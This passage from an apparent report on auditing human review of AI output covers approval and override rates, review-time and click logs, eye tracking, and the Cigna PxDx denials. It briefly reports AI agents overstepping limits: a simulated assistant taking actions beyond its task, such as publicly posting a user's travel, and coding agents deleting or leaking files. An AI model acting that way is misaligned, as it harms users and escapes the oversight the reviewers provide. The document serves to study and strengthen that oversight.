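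When errors cluster, the 352 audits amount to fewer than 352 independent observations. A hundred refunds calculated by the same faulty line of code, for example, are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Clustering also makes the average error rate a poor guide to where reviewers should spend their time. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes involve dates, 10% of those are wrong, and the changes that don't involve dates are all correct. The average error rate is 1%, so a reviewer who treats all changes alike spends 50 seconds on each and catches 15% of the errors. If she instead spends 12.3 minutes on each date change and no time on the rest, she catches 92% and spends 24 seconds more per change, averaged over all 1,000 changes. To do this she has to know which changes are risky, but in this case she could find them by searching for the word "date".

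### When someone else pays for the mistakes

The best checking time is best for someone who bears all the consequences of a missed error, and reviewers seldom do. Suppose a missed error takes up 600 minutes of people's time, but only 60 of those minutes fall on the developer who missed it, and the rest fall on support staff and customers. For her, *q*† is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, her best checking time is zero, although the company would like her to spend 12 minutes. She then lets through about twelve times as many errors as she would if she checked for 12 minutes, even though she is neither mistaken about the AI nor lazy in the ordinary sense.

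*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand or hand it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's output. Her employer has more at stake than she does. More effort makes her more likely to find an error, but with diminishing returns, as in the search law. Unlike in Lijo's model, she may also fail when she redoes a task after finding an error.

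In Lijo's formula, checking time shrinks smoothly as the AI improves, but Huang and colleagues found that a worker's behaviour can change abruptly because her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can take her from doing all the work by hand to approving all of the AI's work unchecked. If the workers who start delegating are bad at spotting errors, a better AI can leave the employer worse off. Workers who overestimate the AI make this worse, but it can occur without any bias.

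Huang and colleagues showed how to fit the model to real data, using records from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 36.8% of cases. The clinician with AI did so in 39.5%, and took about a third less time than without it. From these figures, they inferred that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors. That estimate is very fragile because the two percentages differ by a single case. It also relies on the model's assumption that the clinician never changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one. If the clinician sometimes did, they must have caught more than 9.3% of the errors to reach the same score. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters from data, not as a test of the model, and it shouldn't count as evidence that clinicians check too little.

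Anyone setting a standard therefore has to include harm to customers and other staff in *c*_d. If *c*_d covers only the consequences for the reviewer, she may meet the standard and still let everyone else down. Some harms, such as a wrong decision about someone's benefits, can't sensibly be measured in minutes, so an organisation or a regulator may have to choose a catch rate for them and allow the time needed to reach it.

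### Writing down the claim before measuring

"A human reviews all AI-generated code" is hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits it. A claim that measurement could prove wrong has to state which errors count, which outputs it covers, what evidence the reviewer has, by when she must act, and what share of the errors she must catch. The subscription company might write:

> Before release, developers will detect and correct at least 90% of the errors in agent-written billing changes that would make a charge or refund wrong by €1 or more. They will have the specification and a copy of the program that they can run on any date, and they will reject at most 5% of correct changes.

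The €1 limit includes the refund error, which cost the customer exactly €1, and excludes ugly variable names. "Agent-written billing changes" includes changes that the tool accepted automatically, so an error in one counts as a miss even though no developer saw it. If the company excludes these changes, it has to say so, and it can't use the result to vouch for its billing code as a whole.

The evidence available to the reviewer matters because a catch rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. A developer who sees only the agent's summary could hardly find the 30-day month, so a test that gave her the full specification would be a poor measure of her ordinary work. "Before release" means that errors she notices afterward don't count as caught. The formula for checking time ignores wrongful rejections, so the claim sets a separate limit on them.

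The 90% comes from the company's costs. At an AI error rate of 10%, with the values used above, the best catch rate is 1 − 0.85/10, or just under 92%. The company could also record the 12 minutes as an expected checking time, but it should keep that claim separate, since a developer can spend 12 minutes on a change without finding anything. Both figures would need revising when a new model arrives.

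The company should decide how much checking to expect before it collects any data. If it measures first and finds a catch rate of 40%, someone will be tempted to argue that the AI is so reliable that 40% is enough. That may be true, but the argument would be far more convincing if the company had written down the error rate and the costs beforehand.

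## Reading approval, override and time records

Once the subscription company has written down what it expects of its developers, the easiest way to start checking is to look at the log it already has. Most review tools record which outputs a person approved, rejected or changed, and when. The company can sometimes use these records to disprove a claim about review, but can rarely use them to prove one, because careful and careless reviewers often leave the same entries.

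### How many outputs a good reviewer overrides

A reviewer overrides an output when she rejects or changes it. Some overrides are catches, which make up *qc* of all outputs, and the others spoil correct outputs, which adds (1 − *q*)*f*:

override rate = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*

She approves everything else. If an AI gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides exactly those and approves 98%. Other reviewers of the same AI would compare with her like this:

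| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Careful | 80% | 1% | 97.4% |
| Rejects one output in 50 at random | 2% | 2% | 98.0% |
| Suspicious but unskilled | 20% | 5% | 94.7% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An auditor who treats a high approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping would rate the suspicious reviewer best, even though that reviewer misses four out of five errors.

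The catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate *q*, because wrongful overrides only add to the total. The subscription company claims that its developers catch at least 90% of errors. If the agent gets 10% of billing changes wrong and developers override only 4% of all changes, they caught at most 40% of the errors, and the claim is false. An override rate of 12% wouldn't settle whether the claim is true. Developers could reach it by catching 90% of the errors and wrongly overriding 3.3% of the correct changes, or by rejecting 12% of all changes at random.

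The company can test a single developer in the same way. If 10% of changes contain errors and she catches 90% of those errors, she should override at least 9% of changes. If errors occur independently, she would then approve 32 changes in a row less than 5% of the time, so a run that long is fair evidence against the claim that she catches 90%. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, equally strong evidence would require a run of 165.

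The override rate is most useful together with the joint error rate. Three imaginary reviewers of an AI with 5% errors all ended up with a joint error rate of 4.85%, though they caught 3%, 60% and 98% of its errors. Their override rates would have been 0.15%, 5.85% and 9.65%, which separates them easily. Subtracting the joint error rate from the override rate cancels the wrongful overrides and leaves *q*(2*c* − 1), so

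*c* = ½ + (override rate − joint error rate) ÷ 2*q*

For the second reviewer this gives 0.5 + 0.01/0.10, or 60%. The formula depends on the same assumptions as the one for the joint error rate, and it is sensitive to errors in the inputs. Here, an error of one percentage point in either rate would change the catch rate by ten points. The formula is mainly useful to someone who has only the totals, since anyone who has marked the individual outputs before review can count the catches directly.

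### A 97% approval rate in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which the company announced an automated replacement for them. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking through by reflex.

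The rate alone can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many of the commands users should have refused. If they should have refused 3%, perfect reviewers would have approved 97%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything they see. But a reviewer who refuses 90% of unsuitable requests and 2% of suitable ones would produce both figures if 42% of plans and 1.1% of commands were unsuitable. Those proportions are plausible because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way of revising it. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention, since the testers approved most of them.

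Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users refused later fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but refusals would also have fallen if a better model had proposed fewer bad commands.

In an experiment, the researcher can fix the error rate in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people who didn't work in software approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the task. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they approved about 73% of all actions. If they had kept the same habits with an assistant that overreached in only 2% of its actions,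 they would have approved 93%, and five out of six refusals would have been mistakes. A perfect reviewer would have approved more, 98%, even though these participants missed two in five bad actions. People may well behave differently, however, when bad requests are rare.

Some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind, but only seven approved the public post.

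### Commands that no one approved

The 97% covers only commands that produced a prompt. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

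Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, standing rules approve 900 automatically, and the user refuses 3 of the other 100. Her approval rate is 97%, but she reviewed at most a tenth of the commands. Standing rules can also raise or lower the approval rate. A user who exempts only harmless commands sees riskier prompts, which she should refuse more often. Users who would have approved everything may have turned the prompts off, which excludes them from the rate.

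Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. Another 35 of Yan's participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because each participant's rules determined which prompts they saw.

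Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default sent commands to an automated classifier for approval instead of to the user. The logs of these sessions mostly contain the classifier's decisions, so a company that wants to measure human review needs a record of whether a person, a standing rule or a classifier let each command run.

A person may approve an action without understanding what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (a few cases involved both). For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine,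 but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what she was agreeing to. Because the collection consists of failures, it can't show how often approval fails, but it does show that paying more attention to prompts would not have been enough.

### Approving each step or stepping in

Experienced users look more careless than beginners if we go only by their approvals. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

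Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey and interview study, gives this some support. In the survey, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. However, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

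Interruptions are weaker evidence of review than they look, because only 32% of them were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, according to the reasons Claude assigned to a sample of 500,000. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. If the 32% applied at every level of experience, corrective interruptions would rise with experience from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, but Anthropic doesn't break the reasons down by experience.

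The differences by experience may also have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Everyone starts with step-by-step approval as the default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published its findings in February. The most experienced group therefore consists of unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

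Some people also approve requests inattentively. Among the respondents of Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people don't like to admit this. One interviewee said that the requests all started to look similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. But three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

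So a user can pay little attention to individual prompts and still monitor the agent's work usefully. Anthropic's figures can't show how common that is, but a company could find out from its own logs by checking whether users interrupted turns in which the agent made a serious mistake more often than ordinary turns. If they interrupted 9% of both, their interruptions would be unrelated to the mistakes.

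Timing also matters, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a folder is too late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, appear to be irreversible, so stepping in later is a reasonable policy for most work. In the failures that Zhong and colleagues studied, most users noticed the damage immediately, but 40% of the damage was impossible to undo. Both findings are based only on reports that gave the relevant information.

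### Twenty seconds for 900 words

Time records can show that a reviewer did not read a whole output, but they can't show that she did. Suppose an AI writes a 900-word report, and the log shows that a reviewer approved it 20 seconds after opening it. To read the whole report in that time, she would have needed to read 2,700 words a minute. If we assume that a fast reader manages 400, she needed two and a quarter minutes, and in 20 seconds she could have read about 133 words, or 15% of the report. Even at 1,000 words a minute she would have needed 54 seconds, so the conclusion that she didn't read the whole report in that time hardly depends on the exact reading speed.

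Even if the log had shown ten minutes, that wouldn't have been proof that she had read anything. She might have left the window open while she made coffee, or read every word without making any diagnostic checks, like the developer who reran the agent's tests.

A short time also doesn't rule out every kind of review. Twenty seconds is enough to compare one total with an invoice, and if the AI's errors are all in the totals, that may be a good check. In Yan's study, participants who saw every action spent about 8 seconds on each prompt and still blocked most of the overreach, because a prompt was only a short description. The minimum time has to be based on the material the reviewer claims to have examined.

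The reviewer may also have read the report before the clock started. She might have seen it in an email and opened the approval page only to click the button, or she might have read an earlier version that differed by 40 words. A company should rule these out before it accuses anyone of skipping the review. Idle windows, by contrast, make reviews look longer than they were. Software can stop the clock after a minute without typing or mouse movement, but a person reading a dense page may not touch anything for that long. It is safer to report the time both with and without idle stretches.

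Batch approval can make logged review times too short or too long. One reviewer reads ten 900-word reports over half an hour and then approves them all within ten seconds, so the log may show one second for each. Another opens all ten in separate tabs, goes to a meeting for half an hour and approves them when he gets back. The log may show 30 minutes for each report, which adds up to five hours of review in a half-hour period.

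Measuring the total time for the session avoids much of this. Ten reports totaling 9,000 words take 22.5 minutes to read at 400 words a minute. If only five minutes passed between opening the first report and approving the last, nobody read them all during the session, regardless of how the software divided the time among them.

### 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, which was much simpler than today's AI. It compared the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna didn't consider medically necessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months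 of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 at a time. The average came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, according to ProPublica's follow-up article.

With an average of 1.2 seconds per case, at most 2% of cases could have had a full minute (1.2 ÷ 60), even if the rest took no time. The number of claims makes it hard to believe that the doctors studied them before the clock started. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked eight hours a day for 40 days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each claim, including any time before the clock started. Alan Muney, whose team created the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

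Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, matches codes without any AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It said that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The statement doesn't include a time per case. Cigna also sent ProPublica four objections to the article, but didn't dispute the 1.2 seconds in any of them.

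Both accounts could be true if "review" means confirming that two codes don't match, which might take a second, but not if it means judging from the patient's records whether a test was necessary. The difference mattered to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. An outside reviewer who did read the medical record found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

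The time record doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. Appeals would be a poor way to count them, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The dispute is now in court, where Cigna (2025) has denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The patients asked a federal court in October 2026 to let them sue as a class of 3 million (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

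### Comparing reviewers with their own past

Times above the minimum are harder to interpret, particularly when a company compares one reviewer with another. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases that Cigna's nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. She cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues, and said that in 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. By her own account, she was slow because she read the medical records and kept finding mistakes in the nurses' files. In one, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby. A company can't tell from a count of cases cleared whether a doctor is slow because she is checking the records or for no good reason.

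Some reviewers also get harder cases than others, and one person's cases can change over time. Suppose a developer always spends 2 minutes reviewing a simple code change and 12 reviewing a complicated one. In January half of the changes she reviews are complicated, and her average is 7 minutes. By June only a tenth are, and her average has dropped to 3 minutes, though she reviews as she did before. A company has to compare review times for changes of similar size, type and risk, or it will mistake differences in the work for differences in how people review.

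Comparing a reviewer's times with her own past times removes differences between reviewers in reading speed and habit. If she used to spend 12 minutes on complicated billing changes and now spends 2 minutes on similar ones, the drop could mean that she has learned where to look, that she has stopped checking, or that the agent has improved so much that 2 minutes is now enough.

The developer's override rate can help separate these explanations if the company keeps auditing the agent's error rate. Suppose the agent still gets 10% of changes wrong. If her override rate has fallen from 9% to 2% along with her review time, she now catches at most 20% of the errors, and practice can't be the whole explanation. If she still overrides 9% of changes, she may simply have become faster, though the log wouldn't show whether she now rejects correct changes and misses errors.

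The company can also compare the beginning and end of a working day. The agent is the same in the morning and the afternoon, and the company can put the changes in random order so that neither half of the day gets the harder ones. If the developer's time per change and her override rate both fall steadily through the day, and this happens day after day, the most likely explanation is that she is checking less.

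## Recording whether the reviewer consulted the evidence

The time record shows that a developer spent 12 minutes on a billing change, but not whether she spent them on the refund formula or the variable names. The subscription company can learn more by putting each piece of evidence on its own screen. The approval page then shows only the agent's summary, and the developer has to click to open the specification, a changed file or a trial run. The software logs each click, so the company knows what she opened before approving the change.

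### Listing the evidence a check needs

The log is hard to interpret until someone has listed what the developer should open. For the 30-day error, she needs either the refund formula and the specification, or a trial run on a date in March. The log doesn't record the calculation on paper that goes with a trial run. The agent's test results don't belong on the list because they don't show whether this error is present.

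An access score is the share of the needed evidence that a reviewer opened before deciding. If there are several ways to make the check, the score should use the one for which she opened the largest share. Suppose a developer needs to compare a formula with its specification. If she opened the specification, the agent's summary and the test results, but not the formula, she scores 50%, because she opened one of the two things she needed.

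Two reviewers can have the same average score even if only one of them ever completes a check. Suppose a check needs four pieces of evidence, and one developer always opens the same three. She scores 75% on every change but never completes a check. Another developer opens all four on three out of every four changes and none on the rest. He also averages 75%, but he could catch most of the errors. The company should also report how often a reviewer opened everything the check required.

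That second figure limits the catch rate. If developers opened everything they needed on only 70% of the changes that contained errors, they can't have found more than 70% of the errors by examining the evidence. They might stop a few more by rejecting changes for unrelated reasons, but a claimed catch rate of 90% would be doubtful. The company needs a list for correct changes too, because developers don't know beforehand which changes are wrong.

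### Checking a diagnosis on a simulated spacecraft

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used this method in a series of experiments on process control. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it, and only for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

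For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a student had to see to verify the diagnosis. This gave them the kind of standard Moray and Inagaki had asked for, though it specified what a good monitor would look at but not how often. They also warned the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that 74% of 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis from a diagnostic aid. During the first nine faults, when the aid was right, the students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had opened 49%. The access records therefore differed between the two groups before the aid made its first error. However, only six students rejected the wrong diagnosis, so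 this is weak evidence that such records can predict who will catch an error.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found no such gap. The 42 students who had an aid opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, but 18 of them still accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Those 18 had not opened significantly less of the evidence than the students who rejected it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not too hard to diagnose.

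*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a further experiment, with 88 participants. The 2012 article includes the same experiment as its second, so the two reports count as one experiment.

| | Students shown a wrong diagnosis | Evidence opened when the aid was right | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Share of those who had opened everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% | 74% | about 20% |
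| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 93.5% | 43% | 61% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 92.0% or 97.4% | 12.5% | 45% |

The 60% is not directly comparable with the figures below it, because Bahner and colleagues counted every relevant reading, while the later experiments counted only those that a student strictly needed. In the 2012 article, students opened fewer of the merely useful readings over time but kept opening the necessary ones, which is a sensible way to save effort. Scoring them against the longer list would have made them look increasingly careless.

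### What people learned from the aid's failures

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no failure. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust in the aid recovered.

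The figures don't show that the extra checking prevented the errors. Reichenbach and colleagues compared access only in the longer sessions, where 2 of 22 students with the early failure and 3 of 22 without it accepted the wrong diagnosis. Nearly all of the difference in errors came from the short sessions, where the counts were 0 of 22 and 6 of 22.

Students also learned to distrust only the part of the aid that had failed. During training, half of the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues met two faults that the aid failed to report. They later looked at the readings more often while no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others. When the aid next missed a fault, 18% of them overlooked it, compared with 80% of the students who had only been told that failures were possible. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did,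 and accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often. A company should therefore measure access to the evidence separately for each kind of output. A developer who has seen an agent break the billing code may read that code closely and still not open the evidence for the agent's security reports.

### Prescriptions and job applications

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each list of requested medicines contained one that the patient should not take. Without alerts, the students missed it in 49% of the scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%. Wrong alerts, which flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, raised it to 78%.

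*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed software logs showing whether students opened a drug reference that was one click away. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when they had wrong alerts than when they had none. Among students with wrong alerts, those who didn't look it up missed the problem more often. Without alerts, looking it up made a clear difference in the scenarios with eight medicines but not in those with three, perhaps because some students already knew the answer.

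However, 46% of students with wrong alerts, and 35% of those without alerts, missed the problem despite opening the entry that would have revealed it. About 46% of those who looked up a safe medicine flagged by a false alert still refused to prescribe it. Students who missed a dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time in the reference and those who caught it spent 28.4%, which is too small a difference between group averages to judge an individual by.

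The researchers scripted these alerts, but hospitals now use machine learning for similar work. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial from February 2026, describes systems that screen prescriptions and suppress alerts they rate as low risk. It warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that the prescription is right. Logging which references pharmacists open for prescriptions without an alert would be a direct way to find out.

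In *Check the box!*, a hiring study by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had set it to rate two applicants for each job too high and one too low. The opening page showed the ratings and a few keywords. Participants could discover the mistakes only by opening further pages on each applicant's education, experience and personality.

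People who used those pages more tended to make better choices. The correlations between the quality of their choices and their time, clicks and visits on those pages ranged from 0.28 to 0.49. The correlations were only 0.12 to 0.23 for the transcripts of applicants' chats with a chatbot, which took one more click to reach. We would expect this difference if it matters which evidence people open, not just how much they click. But people who are careful or good at judging applicants may both open more pages and choose better, so the correlations don't show that opening the pages improved anyone's choices.

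A second result from the same experiment strengthens this doubt. Kupfer and colleagues warned some participants that such systems make errors and told them to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group visited about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8 for people who weren't warned. Yet they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job, though there was little room for improvement because every group picked more than four of the five right applicants on average. The warned group rated their own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions behind that rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

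### Looking without seeing

A reviewer can open a page without taking in what is on it. In the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. The 24 students who rejected it may all have done the same, so at least 11 in 35, or 31%, of the students with a perfect access score for that fault got it wrong. The same calculation for the experiment with 88 students gives at least 5 in 82, or 6%. These figures are too far apart to provide a standard amount by which a company could reduce its own access scores.

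Manzey and colleagues doubted that the students had misunderstood the evidence, because the students had trained for hours and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent the same time as usual, which suggests that they were still clicking through the readings as they had been trained to but had stopped paying attention. On the earlier faults, where the aid was right, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading, so nobody could have used those times to tell the groups apart.

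If a manager responds by making reviewers keep each page open longer, the change could easily fail, because the extra time may be a result of noticing the error. Reviewers stop to think when they see a number that doesn't fit, and a compulsory wait won't give them a reason to think about a number they haven't noticed.

In the later experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the program as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the important ones compared. Five students had opened everything and still accepted the diagnosis. Four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much too low. The fifth described the contradiction accurately but could give no clear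 reason for ignoring it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

This is good evidence that some people look at information without noticing it, though it comes from very few people. The three students may also have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it, because they had just accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal flow. Similar lapses occur without AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% failed to notice a gorilla that the researchers had inserted, 48 times the size of an average nodule. The comparison is loose, because the radiologists had no reason to expect a gorilla, whereas a reviewer has at least been told to expect errors.

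An access log can therefore show that a reviewer didn't check something, but not that she did. If the developer opened neither the formula nor a trial run, she did not check how the program calculates refunds, unless she saw the same evidence elsewhere. If she opened the formula and the specification, the log doesn't show whether she compared them.

The company can narrow this down by asking the developer a question after some approvals, before anyone tells her whether the change was right. "How many days does the formula use for March?" is a better question than "Did you read the formula?" because she can't answer it correctly just by saying yes. A wrong answer is a reason to doubt her check, while a right one shows that she read the line but not that she noticed anything wrong with it.

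### Following the reader's eyes

A radiologist can see a whole mammogram (a breast X-ray) without opening separate pages. Researchers can use an eye tracker to record which parts she looks at. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes one that shines infrared light on the reader's eyes and films the reflections. Software then uses the reflections to calculate where on the screen she is looking. The basic unit is a fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers have also recorded the gaze of programmers who work with coding agents.

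*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) reported on 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the AI, the radiologists looked closely at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on the part that contained a cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). They were also better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They took about as long with the AI as without it.

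AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports on a University of Nottingham study published a year later. When the AI wrongly gave no warning, the share of cancers that a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. So radiologists searched less in both studies, but their results improved in one and worsened in the other on the cancers the AI missed. The amount of searching is therefore a poor measure of review by itself. It matters whether the reader looked at the place where the AI made its error.

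Eye tracking may reveal a problem only when the AI is wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the Nottingham readers' gaze changed only when the AI's suggestions were false. A hospital that tracked eyes during ordinary work, with an AI that is nearly always right, might see nothing unusual. The changes can also be tiny. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, fixations on the AI's false alarms lasted 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds without AI. Researchers can detect that difference over many fixations, but they couldn't use it to decide whether a particular radiologist had examined a particular image.

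The effect also depends on the task and the display. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study from January 2026, used chest X-rays on which software had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. Radiologists took longer and looked at more of the lungs when the boxes were on screen. A hospital therefore can't take a normal range for these measures from someone else's study.

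Eye tracking records where the eyes point, not what the person takes in, so it can't rule out looking without seeing. It is also weaker than a click log at showing that someone skipped a check. A student who never clicked on the nitrogen flow could not have known it, but a radiologist can notice a shape at the edge of her vision and correctly dismiss it without looking straight at it. Without AI, the radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues found 82% of the cancers while looking closely at about a ninth of the breast. That fraction depends on the researchers' convention of counting everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, or about 2.6 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away.

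Laboratory cases are also unusual. Half of the women in that study had cancer, compared with about 0.4% in North American screening, according to an editorial by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Wolfe pointed out that a disease's prevalence significantly affects how people search for it. Gaze patterns from the study may therefore be a poor guide to how people search during a morning of screening with no cancers.

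### How clicks change the checking

Hiding evidence makes it harder to look at. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary evidence when a check took two readings and 93.1% when it took three or four. When they also had to operate the system to tell two faults apart, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The differences are modest, but the students were paid volunteers who had been told to check. If the subscription company moves the specification from the approval page to a separate tab to record whether developers open it, some who used to glance at it will stop, and the reviews will get worse.

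Having to click to see evidence can also encourage checking. A button labelled "Specification" reminds the developer that a specification exists, and a row of unopened buttons works like a checklist. If evidence disappears after ten seconds, a reviewer has to remember one figure while she opens the next, which is harder than comparing two documents side by side. A company can avoid most of these effects by logging when reviewers open the files, attachments and tabs it already has. If it has to add new divisions, it should give a random half of the reviewers the old layout for a while and compare how many errors each half catches. The software should also ignore pages that open automatically, or anyone who uses a button that opens every file at once will be recorded as having consulted all the evidence.

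### Memory and outside sources

An experienced developer might not open the specification because she wrote it. Another might use a printed copy, ask a colleague, or paste the code into a chatbot. None of these appear in the access log, and some are better checks than the one on the company's list. The researchers in the prescribing experiment avoided part of the problem by telling students to use only the built-in drug reference. A company can do the same for a short test, but it would be foolish to forbid good sources permanently just to keep the log complete.

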